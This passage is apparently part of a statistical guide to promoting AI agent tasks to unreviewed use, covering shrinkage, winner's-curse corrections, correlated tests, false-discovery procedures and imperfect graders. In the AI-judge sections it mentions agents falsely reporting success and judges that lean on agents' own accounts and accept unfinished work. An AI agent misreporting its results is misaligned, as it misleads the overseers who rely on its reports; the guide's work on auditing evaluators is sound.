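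Covariates, or known features of each task, offer a compromise. The textbook chapter's example is a potential kidney donor aged 55. Among 157 healthy volunteers who had taken a difficult test of kidney function, the only 55-year-old scored −0.01, but a straight line fitted to everyone's scores by age gave −1.46 for age 55, and most statisticians would trust the line's estimate. An organisation could similarly predict reliability from the number of steps in a task or the length of its documents, and shrink each task towards its own prediction instead of the portfolio average. A long task would then be compared mainly with other long tasks, without a hard boundary between groups.

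Opinions can enter in the same way, but with more risk. In Efron's gene example, a candidate with a 90% prior chance of being a false lead still has a 40% chance after the data are considered. If the researchers had good reason to set the prior chance at 50%, the result would fall to 6.9%. An enthusiastic manager could use the same arithmetic to get a favourite task promoted, so the organisation should fix its priors and covariates in advance, as it does its families. Xiang and colleagues similarly point out that the local rate suits someone who has no other information to distinguish the tasks, and that anyone who does may need a smaller comparison group.

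A single Beta distribution can have the wrong shape for a portfolio. The first 400-task portfolio has one cluster of tasks at 99% and another at 90%, but a single Beta with the same average and spread puts many tasks between the two, where there are none. This is why the straight-line rule overstated the later failure rate of perfect scorers. The single Beta also gives a task with 50 clean runs a 22% chance of being unfit, when the true figure is 2.5%. A mixture of two Beta distributions could represent both clusters and would shrink a perfect score much less. Tironi and colleagues rarely needed a mixture, but their benchmarks may not resemble a portfolio that combines routine tasks with difficult ones.

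Efron and Morris's remedy was to limit how far shrinkage could move any estimate. With one limit, Clemente's prediction rose from .290 to .334, much closer to the .346 he achieved, and the total error for all 18 players also fell slightly. A tighter limit lost some of the gain. The limit made the prediction for Thurman Munson worse. He had started at .178 and went on to hit .316, so more shrinkage would have helped. For promotion tests, the limit would have to use a noise level taken from the whole portfolio, because the standard error calculated from a perfect score alone is zero.

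Shrinkage can also raise the estimate for a bad task when most of the other tasks are reliable, which is the more dangerous error when nobody will check the work. In a portfolio where reliability follows a Beta(190, 10) distribution, nearly all tasks are close to 95% reliable, so a task that succeeded in 45 of 50 runs gets an estimate of 94%, four points above its own record. An organisation worried mainly about false promotions could limit upward adjustments more tightly than downward ones.

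## Correcting the scores of the tasks that passed

After choosing which tasks to promote, an organisation needs to forecast how often they will fail. Their test scores are too optimistic for this, because tasks that got lucky in testing are more likely to pass. In the 400-task example, the promoted tasks failed 0.77% of their test runs but will fail 1.90% of later ones. Statisticians have developed several corrections, mostly for online experiments, genetics and leaderboards, and only some of them suit promotion tests.

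### The size of the winner's curse

For a task with reliability r, the *winner's curse* is the expected gap between its score and its reliability, given that it passed:

winner's curse = average score when the task passes − r

Suppose again that each task gets 50 runs and passes with at most one failure.

| Reliability | Chance of passing | Average score when it passes | Winner's curse |
|---|---|---|---|
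| 99% | 91% | 99.3% | 0.3 points |
| 97% | 56% | 98.8% | 1.8 points |
| 95% | 28% | 98.6% | 3.6 points |
| 90% | 3.4% | 98.3% | 8.3 points |

The average passing scores are nearly the same because a task can pass only by scoring 98% or 100%. A task whose reliability is well above the pass mark needs hardly any luck to pass, and the lower its reliability, the more luck it needs.

The winner's curse is larger when the test is noisier, so a longer test reduces it. With 200 runs and up to four failures allowed, the pass mark is still 98%, but the curse falls from 0.33 to 0.09 percentage points for a task with 99% reliability and from 1.8 to 1.4 points for one with 97%. A task with 90% reliability almost never passes the longer test.

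For normally distributed scores with standard error σ and a pass mark K, the curse is

σ × φ(z) ÷ (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (K − r) ÷ σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of z. *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the equivalent formula for experiments that can pass in either direction. The curse is 0.8σ for a task at the mark, 0.06σ for a task two standard errors above it, and 2.4σ for a task two standard errors below it.

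Much of the research concerns a different problem, picking the single best candidate. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, distinguish *ranking bias*, which comes from sorting many noisy results, from *selection bias*, which comes from applying a threshold. A top-ranked candidate's bias depends on how many other candidates there were and how close they were. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measured this bias for prompts given to two small language models. It grew with the number of prompts and reached 8.8 points on one task when researchers picked the best of 100 prompts using 100 examples.

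Promotion is different because every task above the pass mark is promoted. If the pass mark is fixed, a task's winner's curse does not depend on the other tasks. Testing 400 similar tasks instead of 40 produces about ten times as many lucky passes, but it does not make each passing score more inflated. A correction that grows with the number of candidates is therefore wrong for promotion. Benjamini-Hochberg is a partial exception because its cut-off depends on the whole portfolio's results.

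### Fresh runs and split samples

The most dependable correction is to give the promoted tasks new reviewed runs and estimate their failure rate from those alone. The new scores played no part in the promotion, so they are unbiased. In the 400-task example, ten new runs for each promoted task, or about 1,012 runs in total, would estimate the overall failure rate of 1.90% with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Ten runs are too few to estimate any one task's failure rate precisely. The organisation also has to count every task it retested. If it drops those that do badly, it is selecting on the new scores too, and the average score of the remaining tasks will again be too high.

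An organisation that can't do more runs could split the ones it has, using 25 to decide and 25 to estimate. If it promoted every task with no failures in the first 25 runs, about 78 fit tasks and 22 unfit ones would pass. On average, the other 25 runs would give the correct failure rate for these tasks, about 3.0%. But if the organisation had used all 50 runs to decide, the promoted tasks would have had a failure rate of only 1.9%.

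*Cross-fitting* uses the data more fully. The organisation selects tasks on one half of the runs and scores them on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. But with two halves, this estimates how tasks do after passing a 25-run test, so it would still give about 3.0%, which is too high for tasks that passed a 50-run test.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated splits in SIREN, a method for reporting results after an automated search for good prompts. The search must first finish and leave a fixed shortlist of prompts. SIREN then repeatedly divides a separate pool of test questions into two parts. It uses one part to weight the prompts, with better scores getting higher weights, and the other to score the weighted mix. The estimate is the average score over all splits, and its confidence interval allows for chance in both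 the weights and the scores. In experiments with eleven open-weight models, using SIREN sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

SIREN's guarantee applies to the fixed shortlist, not to the search that produced it. It also requires weights that change smoothly with the scores. At the main setting, a prompt that scores 90% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 80%, so the estimate is close to the average for the whole shortlist. A promotion rule switches abruptly from no to yes at the pass mark, so the guarantee does not cover it, but the principle of separating selection from scoring still applies.

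### Correcting a score without using the other tasks

*Conditional estimation* finds the reliability, r, that best explains a task's result, given that the task passed. This is the value of r at which the winner's curse equals the observed score minus r. The method needs no new runs and no assumptions about the rest of the portfolio.

Estimating a task's reliability by conditioning on the pass fails badly on short promotion tests. Suppose a task passed with one failure in 50 runs, the most the test allows. The less reliable a task is, the larger the share of its passes that include a failure, so the best-fitting estimate of this task's reliability is zero. With 200 runs and up to four failures allowed, the method gives a sensible 97.6% for a task with three failures but zero for a task with four. Conditioning on the pass leaves out the most useful evidence, which is that a very unreliable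 task would hardly ever have passed.

The problem also occurs with normally distributed scores. *Location Characteristics of Conditional Selective Confidence Intervals via Polyhedral Methods* (2025) shows that the upper end of a result's conditional confidence interval falls below the threshold, and eventually below zero, as the result approaches the threshold. Forde and colleagues found that conditional methods performed poorly in genetic studies, especially with large samples. These methods correct each result separately, so they cannot use the other results to estimate how common large effects are.

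The economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey developed related methods for the winner of a comparison, which Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Valuing Winners*. One method conditions on which candidate won and gives an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low, but its confidence interval can be infinitely long when the leading candidates are close. A second method, the projection interval, is wide enough to cover all the candidates at once, whichever wins. The hybrid method calculates the conditional interval but keeps it within the projection interval.

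The hybrid method's coverage guarantee holds on average over all possible winners but no longer for each particular winner, according to *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024). In the simulations in *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), the width of the hybrid intervals varied a lot, though less than with the purely conditional method. The hybrid method also needs normally distributed results with a known or estimable covariance, according to *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024). Pass rates near 100% on short tests are far from normally distributed.

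For independent tasks with a fixed pass mark, the conditional method reduces to conditional estimation and has the same flaw. The projection idea still works, because intervals that cover all the tasks also cover those that pass, but it gives a much weaker bound for each task. For a single task, 50 clean runs show with 95% confidence that reliability is at least 94.2%. If the bounds for all 400 tasks must hold together, the same 50 runs show only that it is at least 83.5%.

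### Tweedie's formula and shrinkage

Other corrections use the whole portfolio's results, including those of the tasks that failed. For normally distributed scores with standard error σ, Tweedie's formula is

corrected score = score + σ² × slope of the logarithm of the score density

The score density describes how common each score is across the portfolio. Where higher scores are rarer, the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score, because a high score there is more likely to come from a less reliable task with good luck than from a more reliable task with bad luck. If the density halves with each extra point, the formula lowers the score by 0.7 points when σ is one point and by 2.8 points when σ is two.

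Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) traces the formula to Robbins in 1956. The formula is useful because it needs only the observed scores, not the distribution of true values. But Forde and colleagues warn that the slope is hardest to estimate at the extremes, where there are few results and where the selected cases lie. Promotion scores also bunch at 100%, where a smooth slope means little, so the beta-binomial model suits them better.

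Shrinkage estimates usually need no further correction for selection. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues prove this for a Bayesian estimate with the right prior. In a promotion test, tasks with the same result all pass or all fail. Removing the tasks that fail the test therefore does not change the proportion of fit tasks among those with, say, one failure in 50.

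The proof does not apply when an organisation tests an unchanged task several times and uses only the runs that passed. The estimate should include every run. The result can also fail if managers promote tasks based on information that the estimate leaves out, such as customer complaints.

Choosing the right prior matters a great deal. Deng and colleagues simulated experiments with three kinds of true effects and measured the typical error for results significant at the 5% level. They estimated each prior from 100 past experiments. The mixture prior combines effects of exactly zero, ordinary effects and a few very large ones.

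| True effects | Uncorrected | Conditional estimate | Normal prior | Mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed | 2.16 | 1.30 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Half zero, half with extreme values | 2.17 | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.28 |
| 90% zero, 10% with extreme values | 2.40 | 1.60 | 3.25 | 1.56 |

The normal prior worked very well when it was correct, but in the hardest case it was worse than making no correction. The conditional estimates were better than the raw results throughout, though their intervals had about five times the usual variance. Deng and colleagues say that shrinkage typically needs at least 50 to 100 past experiments. If the prior has the right form, having to estimate it causes little loss in large collections. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022), which tested the selection of the top 10% of 4,677 experiments, found that this loss falls in proportion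 to the number of experiments.

Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, designed their *hybrid shrinkage* to do less damage when the prior is wrong. It shrinks a large observed effect less than a small one. With an observed effect x and noise variance σ², the estimate is

x × v ÷ (v + σ²), where v = (x² + τ) ÷ 4

The value τ comes from past experiments and measures how much true effects vary. If τ and σ² are both 1, ordinary shrinkage keeps half of every effect. Hybrid shrinkage keeps 33% of an effect of 1 and 87% of an effect of 5.

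Mudd and colleagues tested this on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants. Measured against the repeat results, the average error (multiplied by 1,000) was 1.280 for the original estimates, 1.121 with ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 with the hybrid, which is 21% lower than the original. Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the repeats.

Shrinking scores towards what similar cases suggest also applies to promotion, but this formula may not. An experiment with a huge effect is probably a real success, but a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, and an unfit task can easily reach that after ten runs, so the best scores may need the most shrinkage. Meta's method also shrinks towards zero effect, and reliability has no equally natural value to shrink towards.

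### The leaderboard bootstrap

A *bootstrap* estimates the effect of luck by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, use one to correct leaderboard scores. They start with every model's result on each of a benchmark's N problems. They draw m problems at random, allowing repeats, and rank the models again on that sample. The winner's score on the sample is usually higher than the same model's score on the full benchmark. After thousands of draws, the correction for first place is

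√(m ÷ N) × average of (winner's score on the sample − the same model's score on all N problems)

The square root adjusts for the extra noise in a smaller sample. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, so they draw 268 problems from a benchmark of 500. A full-size draw would underestimate the role of luck among equally good models, because the chance gaps between their scores would count as real differences. In a smaller sample, noise is more likely to outweigh those gaps.

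On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering problems with results for 173 models, the correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores by 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score in 2025 were smaller than this correction. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 points on a set of 988 problems to 3.86 points on a set of 50.

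To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on a random half of each benchmark and scored them on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction cut the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. The 2.38 figure overstates the error on full leaderboards, because a benchmark half the size has about 1.4 times the bias. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, the correction cut the winner's average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error of a single winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55, because the correction removes the average amount of luck and any particular winner may have had more or less.

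The method can also overcorrect when there is a clear winner. With two simulated models 10 points apart on 500 problems, the true winner's curse was 0.008 points, but it subtracted about 0.18.

This correction applies to a leaderboard position, which a promoted task doesn't have. The closest equivalent would be to resample each task's own runs and apply the pass rule again. But if all 50 of a task's runs were clean, every resample will be clean too, so its correction is zero. In the 400-task example, about three fifths of the promoted tasks have perfect scores.

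### Choosing a correction for a purpose

Berman and colleagues compared corrections on seven targets. They distinguish the *selective* winner's curse, the gap between the winner's score and its own true value, from the *global* winner's curse, the gap between that score and the true value of the best candidate. *Regret* is the loss from picking a candidate that is not the best. The three are related:

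selective curse − global curse = regret

For each kind of curse, they measured average bias, mean squared error and how often confidence intervals contained the true value. They also measured regret, which was the seventh target.

No method was best on all seven. In simulations based on data from an online testing platform, cross-fitting was best for selective bias, shrinkage for squared error, and uncorrected scores for choosing the winner. Empirical likelihood, which does not assume normally distributed results, gave the most reliable intervals. When the outcome was only success or failure, the rankings for bias and error barely changed, but the intervals from sample splitting and the hybrid method contained the true value too rarely in small samples.

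These simulations pick one winner from a few candidates, so their rankings of the corrections may not hold for promotion. The best correction still depends on how the organisation will use it. An unbiased estimate is useful for forecasting the total number of failures, even if its errors for single tasks are large. For judging one task, a slightly biased estimate with less noise may be better. Only the selective curse matters for either purpose, because promotion has no single best task to compare with.

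### Forecasting the portfolio's failures

The expected number of failures is the sum, over all promoted tasks, of

future runs × estimated failure rate

In the 400-task example, the true expected total for another 50 runs per promoted task is about 96 failures. Different methods forecast very different totals:

| Method | Forecast number of failures |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected test scores | 39 |
| Shrinkage with a single Beta distribution | 208 |
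| Lee and Shen's total correction | 115 |
| Cross-fitting with one run held out at a time | 100 |
| Shrinkage with the correct two groups | 96 |

The single Beta distribution does even worse than the uncorrected scores because its shape doesn't fit this portfolio and it greatly overstates the failure rate of tasks with perfect scores.

Lee and Shen's method, which Deng and colleagues describe, corrects the total rather than individual results. In this example, it treats each task's observed pass rate as its true reliability and multiplies the task's chance of passing by its winner's curse. Adding up the results for all 400 tasks, including those that failed, gives about 75 extra failures. That is too many, because an observed rate can overstate a task's reliability. For example, a task with two failures in 50 looks 96% reliable, which would give it a 40% chance of passing a second test, but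 most such tasks are only 90% reliable and have a 3.4% chance.

Holding out one run at a time avoids both problems. For each run of each task, the organisation checks whether the task would have passed on its other 49 runs with at most one failure. If so, it counts the held-out run. Only three kinds of task contribute:

- Tasks with no failures contribute 50 successful runs each.
- Tasks with one failure contribute 49 successful runs and one failed run each.
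- Tasks with two failures contribute only their two failed runs, because they pass only when one of those is held out.

There are about 39 tasks with one failure and 31 with two, so the method counts about 101 failures in 5,122 runs, or 1.97%. This is slightly above the true 1.90% because a 49-run test is a little easier to pass. In a single round, the forecast would typically miss the expected total by about 18 failures, compared with 21 for a retest of ten runs per task. The method needs no extra runs or prior, but it requires independent runs, a pass rule fixed in advance, and results for the tasks that narrowly failed.

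Even with the correct two groups, the forecast of 96 has a 95% range of about 65 to 128. Some of that range comes from chance in the future runs, but most of it comes from not knowing how many of the promoted tasks are unfit.

A large future workload can make the range of likely failures much wider. Suppose a promoted task failed once in its test and will run 10,000 times a month. Its estimated failure rate is 3%, so the forecast is about 300 failures a month. But the task has a 78% chance of being fit, with about 100 failures a month, and a 22% chance of being unfit, with about 1,000. An organisation with a limited budget for retests should therefore spend more of it on the tasks that will run most often.

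## When tasks and test runs are not independent

Most of the calculations so far assume that each run is independent evidence and that luck on one task is unrelated to luck on another. Those assumptions fail when an organisation repeats the same cases, tests many tasks on the same records, or has one judge grade everything.

### Runs that repeat the same cases

Runs of the same case tend to succeed or fail together, because much of the difficulty lies in the case itself. The correlation between them, ρ, is 0 if all cases are equally hard and 1 if each case either always succeeds or always fails. With m runs of each case, the variance of the pass rate is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the *design effect*:

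design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The *effective number of runs* is the number of runs divided by the design effect. Suppose a promotion test runs 10 cases five times each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 50 runs are worth about 17 independent runs. A task with exactly 95% reliability has an 8% chance of a perfect score on 50 different cases. With the repeated cases, it has a 31% chance if the success rates of cases follow a Beta distribution.

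Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured this effect in several collections of agent runs. Their "task" is one fixed assignment, which corresponds to a case here. One collection had 520 computer terminal sessions, about 40 on each of 13 assignments. With ρ at 0.43, the design effect was 17.6, so the 520 sessions carried about as much information as 30 independent ones.

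Gan and colleagues studied how much human review an AI judge could replace. Their judge scores each session, and the system rejects those below a threshold without showing them to a person. A *certificate* is a guarantee, with 95% confidence, that no more than a set share of these rejections are wrong. The standard certificate treats all sessions as independent.

It did badly on a different collection of 512 sessions on 32 simple browser assignments, with ρ at 0.80. With a 20% error budget, it allowed the judge to reject 98% of the sessions. Gan and colleagues redrew the 32 assignments at random many times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the error. The error exceeded the budget in 17.5% of the redraws, although the certificate had guaranteed at most 5%. Only 16% of the original sessions had succeeded, so rejecting almost everything happened to fit the budget, but a redraw with a few more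 easy assignments was enough to push the error over it.

Their alternative, a *task-level bootstrap*, uses the same kind of redraw to choose among 40 thresholds fixed in advance. For each threshold, it repeatedly redraws assignments, keeping each assignment's sessions together, and calculates the error each time. It accepts a threshold only if the error stays within budget in at least 99.875% of redraws, because a Bonferroni correction divides the 5% allowance by the 40 attempts. It then picks the accepted threshold that saves the most review.

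Stricter methods certified nothing with a 10% budget, mainly because they had too little data. With the correction for 40 thresholds, an exact test needs at least 64 independent rejections without a mistake. One method kept a single session per assignment, but four of the seven collections had fewer than 64 assignments. Another divided the number of sessions by the design effect, which reduced the 512 browser sessions to 39. A third allowed for the largest possible differences between assignments. The collection with the most assignments, 382, failed instead because the judge barely distinguished its successes from its failures.

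The bootstrap's guarantee is approximate and improves with more assignments. In simulations with at least 20 assignments, it failed in no more than 1% of trials. But the standard certificate's guarantee also held in those simulations, and in three more that Gan and colleagues designed to break it. The evidence against the standard certificate comes from redrawing one real collection.

Using the bootstrap for promotion has two further problems. First, it cannot produce failures that the test did not contain, so if all 50 runs are clean, every redraw is clean and the estimated error is always zero. Second, the certificates mostly covered rejecting bad work. When Gan and colleagues asked how many sessions the judge could approve without human review, which is closer to promotion, no collection earned a certificate with a 10% budget.

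Using a new case for every run avoids the problem. If an organisation already has repeated runs, it can pick one run of each case at random and calculate the p-value from those. The test then uses fewer runs but is valid, provided the cases are a random sample of the task's work.

### Tasks that share their luck

An organisation's tasks often use the same model, tools and prompts, so a weakness in the model can lower reliability on many tasks. The tests are meant to measure this effect, but chance can raise many tasks' scores at the same time, for example if the tests happen to include few of the inputs that trigger the weakness.

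In the earlier 200-run example, 100 tasks are 99% reliable and 300 are exactly 95% reliable. Suppose the organisation draws 200 customer records at random and tests every task on them. Suppose also that the 300 unfit tasks all fail on the same difficult 5% of records, while the fit tasks fail independently. Each task's p-value is still valid because the records are a random sample, but the unfit tasks now either all pass the test or all fail it.

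In about 94% of rounds, the sample contains at least six difficult records, and Benjamini-Hochberg with a 10% limit promotes about 86 fit tasks and no unfit ones. In the other 6%, the sample contains five or fewer, and the procedure promotes all 300 unfit tasks along with about 98 fit ones. About three quarters of the promotions in those rounds are false, but the average false share over all rounds is about 4.7%, well within the limit.

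The stricter goal that Hemerik describes limits the chance of a bad round, but not how bad that round can be. In the customer-record example, Benjamini-Hochberg already keeps the false share below 10% in more than 90% of rounds.

Biological data show the same pattern. Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, created thousands of datasets with no real effects by shuffling the labels on real samples or by simulation. On DNA methylation data, Benjamini-Hochberg with a 5% limit correctly reported nothing in more than 95% of the datasets, but in the rest it sometimes reported up to 20% of all the features tested. On a set of about 65 metabolites, the figure occasionally reached about 85%. When tests are strongly correlated, hundreds of findings can all be false, so a long list of promotions offers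 little reassurance if the tasks shared their test records.

The average guarantee is fairly robust for promotion tests. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, notes that it holds for one-sided tests with normally distributed scores if no unfit task's score is negatively correlated with any other task's. Promotion tests are one-sided, and an easy batch of records would usually raise every task's score. Negative correlations can break the guarantee. In cases Lei constructs, unfit tasks tend to do well when fit ones do badly, and the FDR reaches about 15% with a 10% target.

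#### Procedures that allow any dependence

The Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure keeps its FDR guarantee under any dependence, but it has to divide the limit by about 6.6 for 400 tasks.

*e-BH* gives the same guarantee without that divisor, but it needs e-values, the winnings from bets against the null hypothesis. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, define it as follows. The organisation ranks the tasks from the largest e-value to the smallest. It finds the largest k for which the e-value in position k is at least

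m ÷ (q × k)

and promotes the first k tasks. The proof is nearly the same as for e-LOND. If the procedure promotes R tasks, each has an e-value E of at least m/(qR), so an unfit one adds at most qE/m to the false share, and independence is again unnecessary.

The table applies these procedures to the customer-record example. For e-BH, the e-value is the wealth from the earlier bet after all 200 runs, with either 80% or 40% of the current wealth staked on each run.

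| Procedure | Fit tasks promoted in a typical round | Chance that all 300 unfit tasks pass |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 86 | 6.2% |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 68 | 0.9% |
| e-BH, 80% stake | 68 | 0.9% |
| e-BH, 40% stake | 0 | 0.9% |

In a typical round, e-BH with the better bet, the 80% stake, misses as many fit tasks as Benjamini-Yekutieli. In exchange for these misses, both procedures cut the chance of the disaster from about one round in 16 to one in 110, though it is just as severe when it happens. The 80% stake works well because it suits tasks that are 99% reliable. With the 40% stake, e-BH promotes tasks only in the disastrous rounds, when 300 lucky tasks lower the threshold for one another.

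Kanduri and colleagues also found that Benjamini-Yekutieli made large batches of false findings rarer and smaller but missed more real effects. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026) describes the procedure as often overly conservative, and *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the FDR under e-BH is often far below its target.

In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for patterns in how other models behave, such as a tendency to draw orange cats. Without statistical control, between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Adding e-BH brought the FDR down to around the 10% target but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries. Some of that loss occurred because half of the queries were used for testing instead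 of searching, a tradeoff that an organisation with an existing list of tasks does not face.

e-BH also becomes stricter if an organisation reserves room for more tests than it runs. If it plans for 800 tasks and tests only 400, each task needs twice as large an e-value. Madras and colleagues designed their own method, DISCO, to avoid this by using the number of hypotheses actually tested, under restrictions on how the search chooses what to test next.

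In the example, testing each task on a separate random set of records would remove most of the shared luck, with no need for a stricter procedure. If the tasks must share records, the organisation can estimate the risk by redrawing the records many times, keeping all the tasks' results for each record together, and counting the promotions in each redraw. If that count varies widely, the organisation has reason to promote in smaller batches or collect more records first.

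### Tasks that share a grader

A lenient grader raises the scores of many tasks at once, and more cases or a stricter procedure for dependent tests will not correct the scores. If a grader catches a share c of the failures and wrongly fails a share w of the good runs, then

graded failure rate = c × true failure rate + w × (1 − true failure rate)

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to adjust the pass mark for an imperfect AI judge. The next table shows the results without an adjustment, using the 200-run example with independent records and Benjamini-Hochberg with a 10% limit.

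| Grader | Fit tasks promoted | Unfit tasks promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 86 | 3 |
| Misses 20% of failures | 98 | 29 |
| Wrongly fails 2% of good runs | 2 | 0 |

If the grader misses one failure in five, 23% of the promotions are false, more than twice the limit. A reviewer who approves every fifth run without reading it has the same effect. A longer test would make this worse, because the unfit tasks have a graded success rate of 96%, above the requirement, so nearly all 300 would pass with enough runs.

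A grader that wrongly fails 2% of good runs stops almost every promotion, because it triples the graded failure rate of a task that is 99% reliable. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the same asymmetry, in which wrongly rejected answers lower high scores and wrongly accepted answers raise low ones. Promotion tests involve high scores, so a grader can look accurate overall and still be too strict to use.

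#### How accurate AI judges are

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 AI judges on 1,019 runs by agents that operate computers and phones. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 91.1% of the successful runs and caught 88.9% of the failed ones. At those rates, a task that is 99% reliable would get a graded success rate of about 90%, so it would almost never pass an unadjusted 95% test. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of the successful runs but caught only 46.3% of the failed ones, so a task that is 90% reliable would get a graded success rate of about 95%.

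More than half of the runs in this benchmark were failures, and many were long, so judges may do better on routine work. Their leniency is still a concern, since wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges. The most common error was accepting an unfinished job. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written reasoning and actions, 22.7% of the verdicts changed, compared with 5% to 7% when they changed the screenshots. An agent that wrongly reports success can therefore mislead a judge on many tasks at once.

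A panel of judges helps little, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the top three was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes in panels of Qwen3 judges, and 0.66 to 0.71 in panels of MiniMax judges. By the design-effect formula, three votes with a correlation of 0.7 carry about as much information as 1.25 independent votes.

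The judge's instructions can also cause shared errors. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples that mostly showed accepted answers raised a judge's acceptance rate to 29.5 points above the human consensus on one dataset and 19.5 points above on another. Examples that mostly showed rejected answers had no matching effect. An organisation that fills a judge's prompt with approved runs, which are easy to find for tasks close to promotion, could inflate scores across its whole portfolio.

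#### Adjusting the pass mark

Feng and colleagues have people label a small sample, use it to estimate the judge's two error rates, and then convert the required failure rate into the equivalent rate in the judge's verdicts. They tighten that threshold to allow for uncertainty in both the estimates and the verdicts. This limits the chance of a false promotion, but strict requirements need a very accurate judge.

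For example, suppose people label 190 good runs and 10 failures, and a judge with Claude Opus 4.8's error rates grades 1,000 further runs of a task. A true failure rate of 5% corresponds to a graded rate of 12.9%, and the allowance for uncertainty lowers the pass mark to about 9.1%. A task that is 99% reliable would have 9.7% of its runs graded as failures on average, so it would pass less than half the time. If people instead reviewed 200 of the task's own runs and allowed four failures, it would pass about 95% of the time. Feng and colleagues likewise found that the judge improves on direct human testing only if its error rates are low enough.

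#### Seeded errors and second reviews

Human reviewers also miss errors. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, leaving about an eighth of the original figure. Omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers miss by adding *seeded errors*, outputs that it knows are wrong, to the review queue. Suppose reviewers catch 32 of 40 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate is 80%, so a true failure rate of 5% would appear as 4%. A single test at the 5% level would need 74 clean runs instead of 59. But with only 40 seeds, the catch rate could be as low as 64%, and the test would need 92 clean runs.

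The seeds have to resemble real mistakes, including omissions and false reports of success. If they are too obvious, the measured catch rate will be too high. Reviewers can know that the queue contains seeds, but not which items they are. The organisation has to remove the seeds before anyone uses the work and leave them out of the task's score. If it also adds some outputs it knows are correct, it can measure how often reviewers fail good work.

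Seeded errors test a reviewer only on the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. To find other kinds, a second person can review a random sample of approved runs, since any missed failures will be among them. The second reviewer can work without seeing the first verdict and check the actual records as well as the agent's report. This will still miss errors that both reviewers tend to overlook.

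Sun and colleagues used a more thorough version to label their benchmark. Three people judged each run independently, and two senior reviewers discussed any run on which the three disagreed. The labelling and later rechecks took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per run. Few organisations could spend that long on every promotion test, but checking a small sample of each reviewer's runs this way would show who is too lenient. Rotating reviewers across tasks also helps, because otherwise all the tasks assigned to one inattentive reviewer could pass together.

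## Whether and how strictly to correct, given the costs

Most of the methods for limiting false promotions require more evidence per task as an organisation tests more tasks. Some researchers dispute this requirement. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued against routine correction in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Correction makes researchers less likely to report associations that don't exist, but more likely to miss ones that do. Rothman also rejected the premise behind correction, that chance is the first explanation for whatever people observe, because empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws.

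Sjölander and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*, object that nobody can say which tests to count. They discuss a Swedish study of whether changes in grandparents' food supply affected cardiovascular deaths among their grandchildren. The study tested eight combinations of grandparent and grandchild's sex, and one had a p-value of 0.04. A critic corrected for 24 tests, because the researchers had also run 16 follow-up analyses. By that logic, enough follow-up analyses could make any finding non-significant. Similarly, a payroll task could miss promotion because another department had tested 300 tasks.

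Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a good model makes separate corrections unnecessary. Their multilevel models shrink uncertain estimates towards the average, as empirical Bayes methods do. They simulated coaching programmes in eight schools, with true effects that differed only slightly, and compared every pair of schools. With ordinary tests, 7% of the comparisons were significant, and 63% of those had the right school ahead. With the multilevel model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right school ahead. At least one comparison was significant in 47% of the simulations with ordinary tests and in 5% with the model.

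One of Gelman and colleagues' arguments doesn't apply to promotion. They doubt that a treatment's effect is ever exactly zero, so they see little point in guarding against false claims of an effect. But the null hypothesis for a promotion test is that reliability is 95% or lower, which is true of many real tasks. They worry more about getting the direction of a difference wrong, and a false promotion is that kind of error.

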